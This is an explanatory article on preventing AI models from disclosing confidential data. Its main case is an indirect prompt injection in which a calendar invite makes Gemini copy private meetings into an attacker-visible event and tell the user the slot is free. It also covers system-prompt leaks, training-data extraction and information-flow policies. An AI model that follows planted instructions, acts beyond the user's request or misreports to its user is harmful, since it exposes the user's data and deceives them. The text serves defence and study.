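# Preventing AI systems from disclosing confidential data under adversarial prompting

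## What can leak and how an attacker makes a model disclose it

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. The assistants that companies build on these models often have access to data that outsiders should not see, such as private emails, company files and the developer's instructions. The model itself may also have absorbed personal details from its training text. Adversarial prompting means writing text that steers a model into doing something its developer or user did not want, such as disclosing that data. Preventing this is partly a problem of machine learning and partly one of computer security, where researchers have long studied who may read a piece of data and who may influence what happens to it.

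### The calendar invitation

In January 2026 the application-security firm Miggo Security reported a flaw in Gemini, Google's AI assistant. To answer questions about a user's Google Calendar, Gemini can read the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) describes the attack step by step.

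The attacker invited the victim to a calendar event whose description contained a request to Gemini in ordinary language: summarise the user's meetings on a certain day, write the summary into the description of a new event, and tell the user that the time slot is free. The invitation then sat in the victim's calendar. The victim did not necessarily have to accept it, since Google Calendar often adds invitations as soon as they arrive (Captain, 2026, *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*).

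The attack took effect when the victim asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's. It then followed the instructions in that event's description by summarising the meetings, including private ones, creating a new event containing the summary, and replying that the slot was free.

The last step depended on the victim's settings. Miggo, quoted by The Hacker News, said the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations". SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) has "some" instead of "many", and SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* omits the condition. Miggo's own wording is the better guide, although it includes no count. The victim's question about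 their schedule set off the attack, so Miggo's claim that the victim never had to take any action is true only in the sense that the victim did nothing unusual. Google confirmed the findings and fixed the flaw, and none of these accounts mentions a theft from real users.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an earlier series of similar attacks on Gemini, which began with an email, a calendar event or a shared document. The attacker needed a laptop, less than a day of preparation and the victim's email address. For most of the attacks, the victim only had to make a common request, such as asking the assistant to read their emails. Later, in June 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that text in phone notifications could steer Gemini too.

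### How text becomes action

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted to numbers. The model computes which token is likely to come next in a sequence, the software appends one, and the process repeats. The model's context is all the text it is given when it produces its next output. In an assistant, the context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, followed by the user's messages. When Gemini answered the user's question about Saturday, its context must also have held that question and a batch of calendar entries, one written by a stranger.

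A model on its own only produces text. To act on the world it needs a program around it that treats certain outputs as tool calls, each consisting of the name of a tool and the parameters to run it with. A program that lets a model call tools in a loop until a task is done is an agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the loop into six steps:

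1. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's prompt.
2. It may fetch further documents from a database.
3. The model may reason about what to do next.
4. The model produces a tool call.
5. The surrounding program executes the call.
6. The result goes back into the context, and the loop starts again from the second step.

In the calendar case, the user's question justified reading the calendar but not creating an event. The result of the first tool call led to the second because the sixth step had put the attacker's words into the same context as the user's. The attacker never logged in to anything or exchanged a message with Gemini.

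An output channel is any route by which data can reach an outsider. The most obvious one is the reply in the chat window, but here the reply was harmless and the data leaked through a calendar entry. Someone monitoring only the conversation would have missed the leak, because they would have seen just a short, polite answer to a question about Saturday.

In indirect prompt injection, the adversarial instructions are in content that the model reads for a user, rather than in what the user types (direct prompt injection). David C gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The candidate does this without access to the recruiter's system.

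### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes an earlier case of this problem. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A new signalling system, standard from the 1980s, stopped this by sending control commands over a separate channel.

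SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a command written in the database language SQL, the visitor can insert a command of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this because the developer writes the command beforehand, with slots for the values, and the database engine never interprets the contents of a slot as a command.

David C warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, because a database engine processes instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He concluded that prompt injection may well never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. This is a practitioner's judgement about current models, not a proof, but the mechanism behind it is not in dispute.

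A better channel would not remove a second difficulty, which is that the user wants the calendar entries to affect what Gemini does. If a description says that the meeting has moved to Thursday, a useful assistant takes this into account and perhaps moves the reminder as well. The content an assistant reads often needs to change what it does, whereas the value in a parameterised query never needs to change the command. Wang and colleagues call a task context-dependent when the agent has permission to let what it finds along the way determine its actions, for instance when it follows a configuration file. They criticise existing defences and benchmarks for largely overlooking such tasks, which makes defences that simply block outside content look more useful than they are.

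Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that give its role, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give each role a different authority. The system prompt is meant to outrank the user, and the model should use tool output as information but not follow instructions in it. But the tags are also tokens, and Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that tool output enters the same token stream as the system prompt and the role tags.

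Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a way to measure how much weight the tags have in practice. They took neutral passages of web text, wrapped each one in five different role tags in turn, and recorded the model's internal activations. They then trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell which tag surrounded the text. Since the passages were identical across tags, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations.

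They then ran the classifier on user messages from 200 real conversations, once with the correct user tag and once with a tag that marked the same words as tool output. Across four models with openly available weights, the classifier still gave the "user" role a probability of 76 to 88 per cent under the tool tag, and never gave "tool" more than 20 per cent. The style of the text influenced the classification more than its tag did. This affected security as well. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a file to an outsider, 2 per cent succeeded in the group where the planted command registered least as user text, compared with 70 per cent in the group where it registered most.

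The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the measurement may not carry over to the largest systems. Not every planted instruction works, either. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections on a web page succeeded in at most 2 per cent of attempts against all but one of the models. Training makes models tend to ignore such text, but their failure rate depends on how the attacker phrases it, whereas a parameterised query has no such failure rate.

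David C proposed a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy. This is a program that an attacker manipulates into using privileges the attacker lacks. The comparison fits the calendar case well because Gemini had permission to read the victim's meetings and the attacker did not, but a paragraph in an invitation was enough to make Gemini use that permission for the attacker.

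### Three kinds of secret

The victim's calendar meetings were data the agent could look up. A model can also disclose two other kinds of secret, which involve different attackers.

A model can leak its training data because it sometimes reproduces passages of that text word for word. If the text contained customer records or unpublished source code, a user may be able to extract them with suitable prompts. An administrator cannot restrict access to such a record as they could in a database, because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) hold no separate entry for it.

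The system prompt can also leak. Developers may regard its wording as a trade secret, and some include more sensitive information, such as internal rules or passwords. The model has this text in its context during every user's conversation. Restricting what the chat window shows does not necessarily prevent a leak. The Hacker News describes a demonstration, which it attributes to the security firm Praetorian, in which an assistant wrote its system prompt into a form field. Praetorian's general point was that data can leak through any field, log, database entry or file to which a model can write.

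| Secret | Usual attacker | What the attacker can write | What the attacker can observe | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data held in the weights | A user of the model, or anyone with a copy of the weights | Their own prompts, as many as the service allows | The model's replies; with a copy of the weights, all its internal values too | The people whom the training text describes, or the owner of that text |
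| System prompt | A user of the application | Their own messages and uploads | The replies, and any field or file that the application fills in for them | The developer, and its customers if the prompt holds passwords |
| User or company data that the agent can read | An outsider | Content that the agent will read later: an email, an invitation, a shared file, a web page | Only what an output channel carries to them, such as a shared event, an email or a web request | The user, the user's employer and the people whom the data concerns |

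When the target is training data or a system prompt, the attacker is usually the user. The leaked data appears in the model's answer to them, and if the model refuses, they can read the refusal, rephrase and try again. Treating documents and web pages with more suspicion does not help, because the hostile text arrives in the user's own messages, which the application exists to respond to.

When an agent can look up the confidential data, the attacker is usually an outsider and the user is the victim. The outsider must get text to the model and get the data back out, so a defender can intervene at either point. If Gemini had been unable to create events that other people could see, the planted request would still have reached it, but the summary would have stayed with the victim. Much of the research on agents assumes this arrangement. Wang and colleagues, for example, class the system prompt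 and the user's prompt as trusted and the results of tool calls as untrusted. This assumption suits a personal calendar but not a public chatbot with a secret system prompt, where the user is the potential attacker.

The table gives the usual case, but there are exceptions. An employee who asks the company's assistant for a colleague's salary is a user attacking data that the agent can read. An outsider may also gain access to the documents in a company's search database, or to the training text, well before anyone asks a question. Wang and colleagues call these two sources "partially trusted", which fairly describes how most organisations treat them.

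### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that only people with permission to read data can learn it, and integrity means that only people with permission to influence data or an action can do so. Either can fail without the other. If a model recites a stranger's telephone number from its training text to a user who asked about something else, confidentiality has failed even though there was no attack. Captain raises the possibility that an attacker could use an invitation to make Gemini recommend a scam website. Integrity would then fail because the attacker decided what the assistant told the user, even though the attacker learned nothing about the user.

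In the calendar case, integrity failed first, when a stranger's text determined which tool Gemini called, what it wrote into the new event and what it told the user. Confidentiality failed as a result, when the contents of private meetings reached someone without permission to read them. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 target integrity and only four target confidentiality. But they observe that attacks on confidentiality increasingly work by hijacking the agent's actions, so defences against integrity attacks are also relevant to preventing leaks.

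If the victim had asked Gemini to summarise their meetings and put the summary into an event that this person could see, Gemini would have made the same tool calls and written the same words in the same place. That would not have been a leak, because the user would have chosen to release the information. Miggo made a related observation that the planted text was harmless in its wording and plausible as a request from the user. A filter that inspects only the wording of the request, or only the outgoing data, has little basis for detecting the attack, since both look the same in the legitimate case. Robust declassification, a condition from security theory, is met only if an attacker can influence neither what a system releases nor whether it releases it. Gemini violated both parts of this condition, and it had no reliable record of who had supplied which words in its context.

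## Deciding what may be released and who may influence the release

Robust declassification is a condition for systems that release secrets on purpose, such as a calendar assistant that tells a colleague its user is busy on Saturday. Researchers first tried a simpler rule that prevents secrets from having any effect on what outsiders see. Hardly any useful program can obey that rule, but the later conditions are all relaxations of it.

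### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer stated this rule, noninterference, in 1982. The earlier Bell–LaPadula model described access-control mechanisms for preventing illegal flows of information but, as Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* points out, did not define the absence of such flows. Goguen and Meseguer divided a system's users into two groups. The first group does not interfere with the second if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. To check this, one can run a record of everybody's commands with and without those of the first group, and compare what the second group sees each time. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, gives the same definition for parts of a system instead of groups of users.

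For a single program, the definition becomes a comparison of two runs. Start the program twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. If an outsider who sees only the public outputs can tell the runs apart, the program violates noninterference. A program can do this without ever copying a secret. In the following line, h is secret and l is public:

```
if h then l := 1 else l := 0
```

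No statement copies h into l, but anyone who reads l afterwards knows whether h was true. Information-flow control therefore has to track the conditions that decide which statements run, as well as the values they assign.

A password checker violates noninterference every time someone uses it. If the password is a four-digit code, a person who types 1234 and gets an error message learns that the code is one of the other 9,999. That reveals very little, but it is a violation because the same input would have produced a different output if the code had been 1234. Publishing an average salary is also a violation. If three employees earn 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, the average is 40,000, and a raise of 3,000 for any of them would change it to 41,000.

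An email assistant that obeyed noninterference would have to send outsiders the same messages whatever was in the mailbox. It could send a fixed out-of-office reply but could not tell a client which afternoon is free. Its developers therefore need declassification, a deliberate release of secret data or of something computed from it. Research papers usually write this as declassify(e), an operation that returns the value of e unchanged but with a less restrictive confidentiality label. A program containing this operation no longer satisfies noninterference, so its developers need another way to tell proper releases from improper ones.

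### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sorted the many proposed rules for releasing confidential data by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

A precise rule about what may be released specifies which secrets an outsider must still be unable to tell apart. If a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, then 4 and 10 must produce the same public output, but 4 and 7 may produce different ones. Under noninterference, all numbers would have to produce the same output.

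Delimited release, a definition that Sabelfeld proposed with Andrew Myers, builds on this idea. The programmer marks certain expressions in the program as escape hatches, and only their values may become public. The test again compares two runs. Their public outputs must match whenever their starting states have the same public data and give every escape hatch the same value.

If the average salary is the only escape hatch, the salaries 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 must look the same to outsiders as three salaries of 40,000. A program that publishes the average passes this test. If someone adds two lines that overwrite the second and third salaries with the first before the program computes the average, it publishes 30,000 in one case and 40,000 in the other. The program now fails, even though the marked expression has not changed, because delimited release evaluates escape hatches on the original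 salaries.

The definition does not settle where a release happens. Sabelfeld and Sands give this example:

```
if true then l := h * h else l := declassify(h * h)
```

The marked release never runs, and the unmarked branch publishes the square of h. The program still satisfies delimited release, because the programmer agreed to publish that value. A rule about "where" could require every release to pass through particular lines of code. It could also require data to pass through a particular intermediate level, much as a company may allow figures to reach journalists only through its press office.

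Rules about "when" often allow a release only after another event, such as releasing a software key only after payment arrives. Other "when" rules concern the effort an attacker needs, for example by requiring that recovering the whole secret take an infeasible amount of computing time. Some rules about "who" record an owner in each label and let only code with that owner's authority declassify the data.

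A policy can answer one of these questions well and still fail because it ignores another. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may release at most four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase, for its records. This answers "what" but leaves open who picks the digits. Suppose that an attacker can pick them, and that the number has 16 digits:

| Purchase | Digits the attacker asks for | Digits known afterwards | Numbers still possible |
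|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 10,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 8 | 100,000,000 |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 13 to 16 | 16 | 1 |

(Real card numbers contain a check digit, which makes the counts somewhat lower.) Each purchase complies with the policy, but after four of them the attacker has the whole number. If the shop always releases the last four digits, a thousand purchases reveal no more than a single purchase does. Both policies limit each release to four digits and differ only in who chooses them.

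### Labels for readers and writers

To state rules about who influences a release, a system must keep track of influence as well as secrecy. Each piece of data therefore gets two labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. With two values for each, there are four combinations. The examples in this table assume that the attacker is someone outside the company:

| Confidentiality | Integrity | Can the attacker read it? | Can the attacker influence it? | Example in an email assistant |
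|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Trusted | Yes | No | The company's published opening hours |
| Public | Untrusted | Yes | Yes | An email that the attacker sent |
| Secret | Trusted | No | No | The user's private notes |
| Secret | Untrusted | No | Yes | A summary of private notes whose content a stranger's email helped to determine |

Mathematicians call this arrangement a product lattice. In a lattice, the labels are ordered from least to most restricted, and any two have a well-defined combination. Public, trusted data is at the bottom because a program may use it anywhere, and secret, untrusted data is at the top. When a program computes something from several inputs, the result is secret if any input was secret and untrusted if any input was untrusted. Data may move up freely, but moving it down takes a special operation. Declassification lowers the confidentiality label, and endorsement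 deliberately changes the integrity label from untrusted to trusted.

The summary that Gemini wrote into the attacker's calendar event was secret because it drew on private meetings, and untrusted because Gemini wrote it on the attacker's instructions.

Two levels are too coarse for a company in which different people are allowed to read the payroll and the legal files. Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, used labels that name people. In simplified form, each label contains a set of permitted readers and a set of possible writers, who might have influenced the data. When a program combines two pieces of data, only people in both reader sets are allowed to read the result, and anyone in either writer set might have influenced it.

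For example, suppose Alice wrote a salary sheet that she and Bob may read, and Chuck wrote a project plan that he and Bob may read. If an assistant summarises both documents, only Bob may read the summary, because Chuck could learn about salaries from it and Alice could learn about the project. The summary's writer set is Alice and Chuck, because either could have affected its wording. Bob can't simply have it sent to Chuck, since this would declassify the part that came from the salary sheet.

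Chong and Myers's labels also record who imposed each restriction, which matters when people disagree about who the attacker is. In their example, Alice and Bob submit secret bids in a series of ten auctions, and the auctioneer's program publishes both bids when each auction closes. Alice worries that Bob might cause the program to publish her bid before he has submitted his own, or tamper with the stored value so that the program publishes another of her secrets, such as her bid in the next auction. Bob has the same worries about Alice, and both have reason to worry about the auctioneer. Chong and Myers therefore require the program to be safe against each participant in turn. A company assistant needs to meet the same requirement, since an employee may be the victim of one leak and the attacker in another.

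### Robust declassification

Alice's two worries correspond to the two parts of robust declassification. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced this property for systems described as sequences of states. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) then defined it for a small programming language and showed how to check programs for it.

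A passive attacker only watches the system, while an active attacker also changes whatever untrusted data and code they can reach. Declassification is robust if the active attacker learns no more about the secrets than the passive one. A reviewer can then check whether what the system releases without interference is acceptable, and rely on robustness to exclude anything worse, without having to imagine every possible attack.

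The formal definition treats the trusted program, c, as having holes that the attacker can fill with code of their own. Let a and a′ be any two attacks, and let M₁ and M₂ be any two states of the computer's memory. The program is robust if

```
⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ ≅ ⟨M₂, c[a]⟩   implies   ⟨M₁, c[a′]⟩ ≈ ⟨M₂, c[a′]⟩
```

Here ⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ is a run of the program that starts in memory M₁ with attack a in the holes. Both ≅ and ≈ mean that two runs look the same to the attacker, and ≅ also requires both runs to finish. A later section covers how whether a run finishes can leak information. Under this definition, if one attack does not let the attacker tell two possible sets of secrets apart, no other attack may do so. Attacks must be fair, meaning that the attacker's code cannot call declassify or directly read or write data when the data's labels forbid it. This restricts the definition to attackers who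 misuse the trusted program rather than bypass it.

The definition involves four runs, one for each pairing of two memories with two attacks. *Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers, 2019), a set of lecture notes, compares this with ordinary correctness, which concerns one run at a time, and noninterference, which concerns two. A log of one conversation with an assistant is therefore not enough to establish that a release was robust, because it does not show what the assistant would have done with a different email in the inbox.

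Myers and colleagues illustrate the condition with a program of one line, in which z is secret and y is public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z) else skip
```

Suppose first that the attacker controls x, and that z is 2 in one memory and 3 in another. If the attacker sets x to false, y doesn't change and the two memories look the same. If the attacker sets x to true, y becomes 2 in one memory and 3 in the other. The program is not robust, because the attacker's choice of x determines whether this difference is released.

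Now suppose that x is true and the attacker can't affect it, but can affect z. The attacker can do this without being able to read z, by causing another secret, w, to overwrite it. Take two memories that differ only in w. If the attacker does nothing, the program publishes the original z, which is the same in both. If the attacker has w copied into z, the program publishes w, so its output differs between the two memories. The release would have happened anyway, but the attacker has changed what it contains.

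If the attacker controls neither x nor z, the program is robust. When x is false, it releases nothing under any attack. When x is true, it releases z under every attack, including the one in which the attacker does nothing. Two memories with different values of z then look different under every attack, so the first half of the definition does not hold for them and they cannot violate it.

The decision to release data may depend on a seemingly harmless value, such as the time of a request. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, describe a service that compares this time with an embargo time and releases new data only if the embargo has passed. If the service takes the time from the request itself, anyone can enter a later time and get the data early. When the data is released then depends on a number the attacker supplied, even though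 trusted code makes the comparison and releases the data.

### Checking the condition before the program runs

Nobody can test robustness by trying every attack on every memory. Myers and colleagues instead gave a set of typing rules, which a compiler applies to the text of a program before it runs, and proved that every program that passes is robust. The rule for declassification is

```
Γ ⊢ e : ℓ′      ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(v)      I(ℓ) = I(ℓ′)      pc, ℓ′ ∈ H_I
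──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                 Γ, pc ⊢ v := declassify(e, ℓ)
```

If the conditions above the line hold, the program may contain the statement below it, which gives the expression e the new label ℓ and stores the result in the variable v. Γ is the table of the variables' labels, and ℓ′ is the label e had before. The program-counter label, pc, records what has influenced whether the program reaches this statement. Inside the branch of an "if x", for example, pc includes the label of x.

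The condition ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(v) means that v must be at least as restricted as the combination of the new label and the program-counter label. Otherwise v could reveal which branch the program took. The condition I(ℓ) = I(ℓ′) means that declassification does not change the integrity label, so a program cannot use it to mark untrusted data as trusted. The last condition, which is specific to robustness, requires both pc and ℓ′ to belong to H_I, the set of trusted labels. The context must be trusted so that the attacker cannot decide whether data is released, and the data must be trusted so that the attacker cannot decide what is released.

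In the one-line program, an untrusted x makes the program-counter label untrusted, and an untrusted z makes ℓ′ untrusted. The compiler rejects the program in either case.

An earlier rule by Zdancewic required only a trusted context. Myers and colleagues show why this was not enough with a program that uses an untrusted value to choose between two secrets, stores the chosen one in y, and then declassifies y. The program declassifies y regardless of the untrusted value, so the context is trusted, but an attacker who controls that value can pick the secret. An email assistant would have the same flaw if it always asked its user's permission before sending "the selected file" but let an incoming email select the file.

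Requiring trusted data also blocks one way to misuse a legitimate release. A password checker is allowed to reveal whether a guess is right. Suppose an attacker can make it treat some other secret number as the stored password, and can then submit guesses. If the secret is either 2 or 3, a guess of 0 fails in both cases, but a guess of 2 reveals which it is. The attacker can use the checker this way to test guesses about any secret in the system. According to Myers and colleagues, many approaches that ignore the origin of data accept this program as secure. Their compiler rejects it because an untrusted guess reaches the comparison whose result the checker declassifies.

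Such rules reject some safe programs because they depend on labels rather than on the values that will occur. For example, they reject a program that publishes something only if h is greater than h, although that condition is never true. This is usually tolerable for ordinary code. The rules are harder to apply to an agent, because a sentence in a model's context has no declared label and nothing in the model corresponds to a program counter. Later sections take up this problem.

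### Letting outsiders influence some releases

An online login page fails robust declassification even when it works as intended. Anyone can type in a guess, so the guess is untrusted, and under the rule above the checker may not declassify the result of comparing it with the password.

Many other legitimate services fail in the same way. Myers and colleagues mention a seller of information whose customers may choose any item they pay for. In Battleship, each player hides ships on a grid, and the opponent names a square and learns whether there is a ship on it, so the opponent necessarily influences what the program reveals. A client who asks an email assistant "Is Thursday possible?" also influences what it reveals, since a question about Friday would have released a different fact.

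Myers and colleagues therefore added endorsement to their language and relaxed the condition to what they call qualified robustness. The programmer marks where outsiders may influence a release. In Battleship, the program endorses the opponent's move, updates the board and declassifies the result for that move. The opponent controls only the choice of square and cannot make the program reveal two squares at once, because the code that limits each turn to one square is trusted.

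The formal definition treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. The attacker's choice of that value therefore does not affect whether the program satisfies the condition, but their influence through any other route still does. The compiler also prevents untrusted data from determining whether the program endorses a value for trusted use. Without this restriction, an attacker could activate an endorsement that the programmer meant for other circumstances and use the result to trigger a release.

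Endorsement is safest after a check. In the embargo example, Askarov and Myers suggest a policy under which the requester may name any time already in the past. The program compares the requested time with the present, endorses it only if it is in the past, and then uses it to decide what to release. Most servers treat untrusted input this way. However, no typing rule can establish that the check is strong enough to justify the endorsement, so a program that endorses all input unchecked will still compile but have no protection.

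Qualified robustness also has weaknesses, some of which Myers and colleagues pointed out themselves. For example, a program might reduce an untrusted number to 0 or 1, endorse the result, and release a secret if the result is greater than 42, which never happens. The program then releases the same secret if another untrusted value is true, which is a real hole. The definition allows the endorsed number to be anything, including 43, so the secret already counts as potentially released and the program satisfies the definition despite the hole. The compiler's typing rules still reject the program, so they are stricter here than the property they were designed to enforce.

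Askarov and Myers object more generally that the earlier conditions automatically count any program that never finishes as robust, even though servers and many assistants are meant to run indefinitely. They instead track what the attacker knows at each point in a run, defined as the set of initial memories compatible with everything the attacker has seen so far. This set shrinks as the attacker learns more, so they can examine how the attacker's actions affect what the attacker learns, whether or not the program ever stops.

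### Endorsing data that its author could not read

Qualified robustness restricts the context in which data can be endorsed, but not how secret that data can be. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) found in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* that this omission allows attacks.

One of their examples is another password checker. It endorses the guess, compares it with the password and declassifies the result, as it should. But its programmer has labelled the guess as secret, which seems prudent because people's guesses often resemble their real passwords. Secret data may flow into a secret variable, so faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can pass in the stored password as the guess. The comparison then succeeds, and the attacker logs in without knowing the password. The mistake is the endorsement, which treats the value as the attacker's own guess even though the attacker could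 not have known it.

Another example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice submits her bid, and the auctioneer passes it on in a form that Bob cannot read but can compute with. Bob submits Alice's bid plus one and wins by the smallest possible margin. The auctioneer's program endorses both bids and then publishes them, which the earlier typing rules allow.

Cecchetti and colleagues therefore propose transparent endorsement, a rule that lets a program endorse data only if the people who supplied it could have read it. Bob can read a bid he thought of himself but not one derived from Alice's, so the program may endorse only the first. Robust declassification and transparent endorsement together make up nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if an attacker can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it.

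Under nonmalleable information flow, each operation depends on the label that the other one changes. With the four combinations from the table above, the rules are as follows:

- A program may declassify data that is secret and trusted.
- It may endorse data that is public and untrusted.
- It may do neither to data that is secret and untrusted.

Cecchetti and colleagues prove that secret, untrusted data remains secret and untrusted in every program that passes their compiler. Earlier systems did not guarantee this, because a program could endorse such data and then declassify it.

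For an assistant, this makes the order of events important. When a client's question about Thursday arrives, it is untrusted and, at least to the client, public, because the client wrote it. A program could then check and endorse the date, look it up in the calendar, and declassify the answer. But if a model reads the client's email and the user's private calendar together and writes a reply, that reply is both secret and untrusted, so it cannot be released under the rules. Most assistants work this way. A later section discusses how to release anything useful from such a mixture.

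### A robust release can still be unwise

Robustness limits an attacker's influence on a release, not what the program may release. A program that publishes the entire customer database every morning is robust if no outsider can affect the database or the schedule. More generally, Sabelfeld and Sands observe that under robust declassification, any leak counts as intended unless an active attacker can affect it.

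Even a policy that specifies exactly what to release can reveal more than its author meant. If a department with two employees publishes its average salary of 45,000, an employee who earns 40,000 can double the average, subtract their own salary and conclude that their colleague earns 50,000. The program that publishes the average still satisfies delimited release, with the average as its escape hatch, and it is robust if neither employee can alter the figures.

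In the notes, Meyers adds random noise to the average for this reason and justifies the release by differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. In Battleship, the rules of the game justify the release. Because the justification depends on the application, a type system cannot be expected to check it. Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four questions but decided against it on similar grounds, because the reasons for a release belong to a system's design and come before the code.

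### A policy for a company email assistant

Suppose that a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their email, calendars and shared files and can write to people outside the company. Its policy for outside recipients might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What may the assistant release? | Whether the employee is free on a particular working day, for at most five days a month across all outside recipients, and never the title, attendees or notes of a meeting. Also any file that the employee has named. |
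| Who may authorise the release? | The employee, for their own calendar and mailbox. The owner, for a shared file. For text drawn from several sources, the owner of every source that the recipient may not already read. |
| Where may it happen? | In one sending function, which handles all outgoing email. No other tool may write to a place that outsiders can read, such as a shared calendar event. |
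| When may it happen? | For availability, once the employee has put the recipient on a list of approved contacts. For a file, after the employee has confirmed both the file and the recipient, and after any embargo has ended by the company's own clock. |
| What may outsiders influence? | Neither the data, nor the recipient, nor the decision to send, with one exception. An approved contact may ask about a day. A program checks that it is a working day within the next 30 days and endorses the request before anything reads the calendar. The answer goes to the address on the employee's list. |

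The last row is the integrity condition. Its exception lets the assistant answer a client's question about Thursday, which robust declassification would forbid. With this exception, the policy requires qualified robustness instead, and the early endorsement keeps the policy within the rules of Cecchetti and colleagues.

The monthly limit serves the same purpose as fixing which digits the shop releases. If the policy allowed one day per email with no total, a contact could ask about each working day in turn and learn the employee's whole month in about twenty emails. The limit of five days is arbitrary, and a salesperson would probably need more. Any limit has to apply to all outside recipients together, because one person can write from several addresses.

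Suppose an approved client emails to ask whether Thursday is possible and adds that it would help to have the third-quarter forecast beforehand. The assistant may answer the question about Thursday, but it may not attach the forecast, because the client would then have chosen which data to release. If the employee reads the email and tells the assistant to send the forecast to this client, the assistant may do so, provided that the file's owner agrees and there is no embargo.

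An instruction such as "Deal with this client's email" is harder to handle because it comes from the employee, and is therefore trusted, but lets the client's text determine everything about the reply. Under this policy, the assistant would answer the question about Thursday and ask the employee whether to send the forecast. Employees may tire of these requests and start approving them without looking, which would let the client choose which file is released.

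## Keeping confidential data out of the model's weights

A company can enforce a release policy in the function that sends its assistant's email, because the salary sheet and the calendar are separate items with owners. Suppose the company also fine-tunes the assistant's model, training it further on old staff emails so that its drafts sound like the company. A salary mentioned in one of those emails may then turn up in a reply to anyone, even though no program looked up the salary sheet and no code declassified the salary. The risk depends on what the model has memorised and how easily somebody can extract it.

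### Testing for memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode the passage in some form. Extraction is getting the model to reproduce it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and later attacks have kept much of their procedure. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes it roughly as follows:

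1. Prompt the model, for example with snippets of ordinary web text, and sample many outputs.
2. Remove duplicate outputs.
3. Rank the rest by how likely they are to be training text. An output ranks high if the model finds it very predictable and a smaller model does not.
4. Check the top candidates against the training data.

OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training set but had drawn it from public sources, so the researchers could check whether the model's outputs appeared in it. Their simplest attack produced nine confirmed matches, and better prompts and ranking methods produced many more.

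An auditor who holds the training data can run a more direct test by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. If it does, the passage is called discoverable. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines extractable memorisation more narrowly, as training data that an adversary can obtain efficiently without knowing the training set beforehand. Much discoverable text is out of reach for outsiders because they don't have the first half. But an employee who has the first page of a confidential contract can prompt the model with it to try to get the second, just as the auditor does.

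The auditor's test usually takes only the model's single most likely continuation, whereas a real user can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore defines a passage as (n, p)-discoverable if n queries produce it at least once with probability p. If one reply contains the passage with probability q, then

```
p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ
```

A passage with a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in any given reply would probably not show up in a single test, but it has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 replies.

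A model can also complete a passage correctly by coincidence, without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from entries written after its training ended. When the model had to complete only ten tokens, it got 7.54 per cent of the training passages right and about 1.84 per cent of the later ones. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore due to predictable text. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

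They applied the same kind of comparison to *The Da Vinci Code* and the open model Llama 3.1 70B, using a later book by the same author as the control. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the book, but only 12.3 per cent of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. At the highest threshold they derived for any of their books, a passage that only just counts as memorised would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. Cooper and colleagues would call text extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and also comes out within a realistic number of queries.

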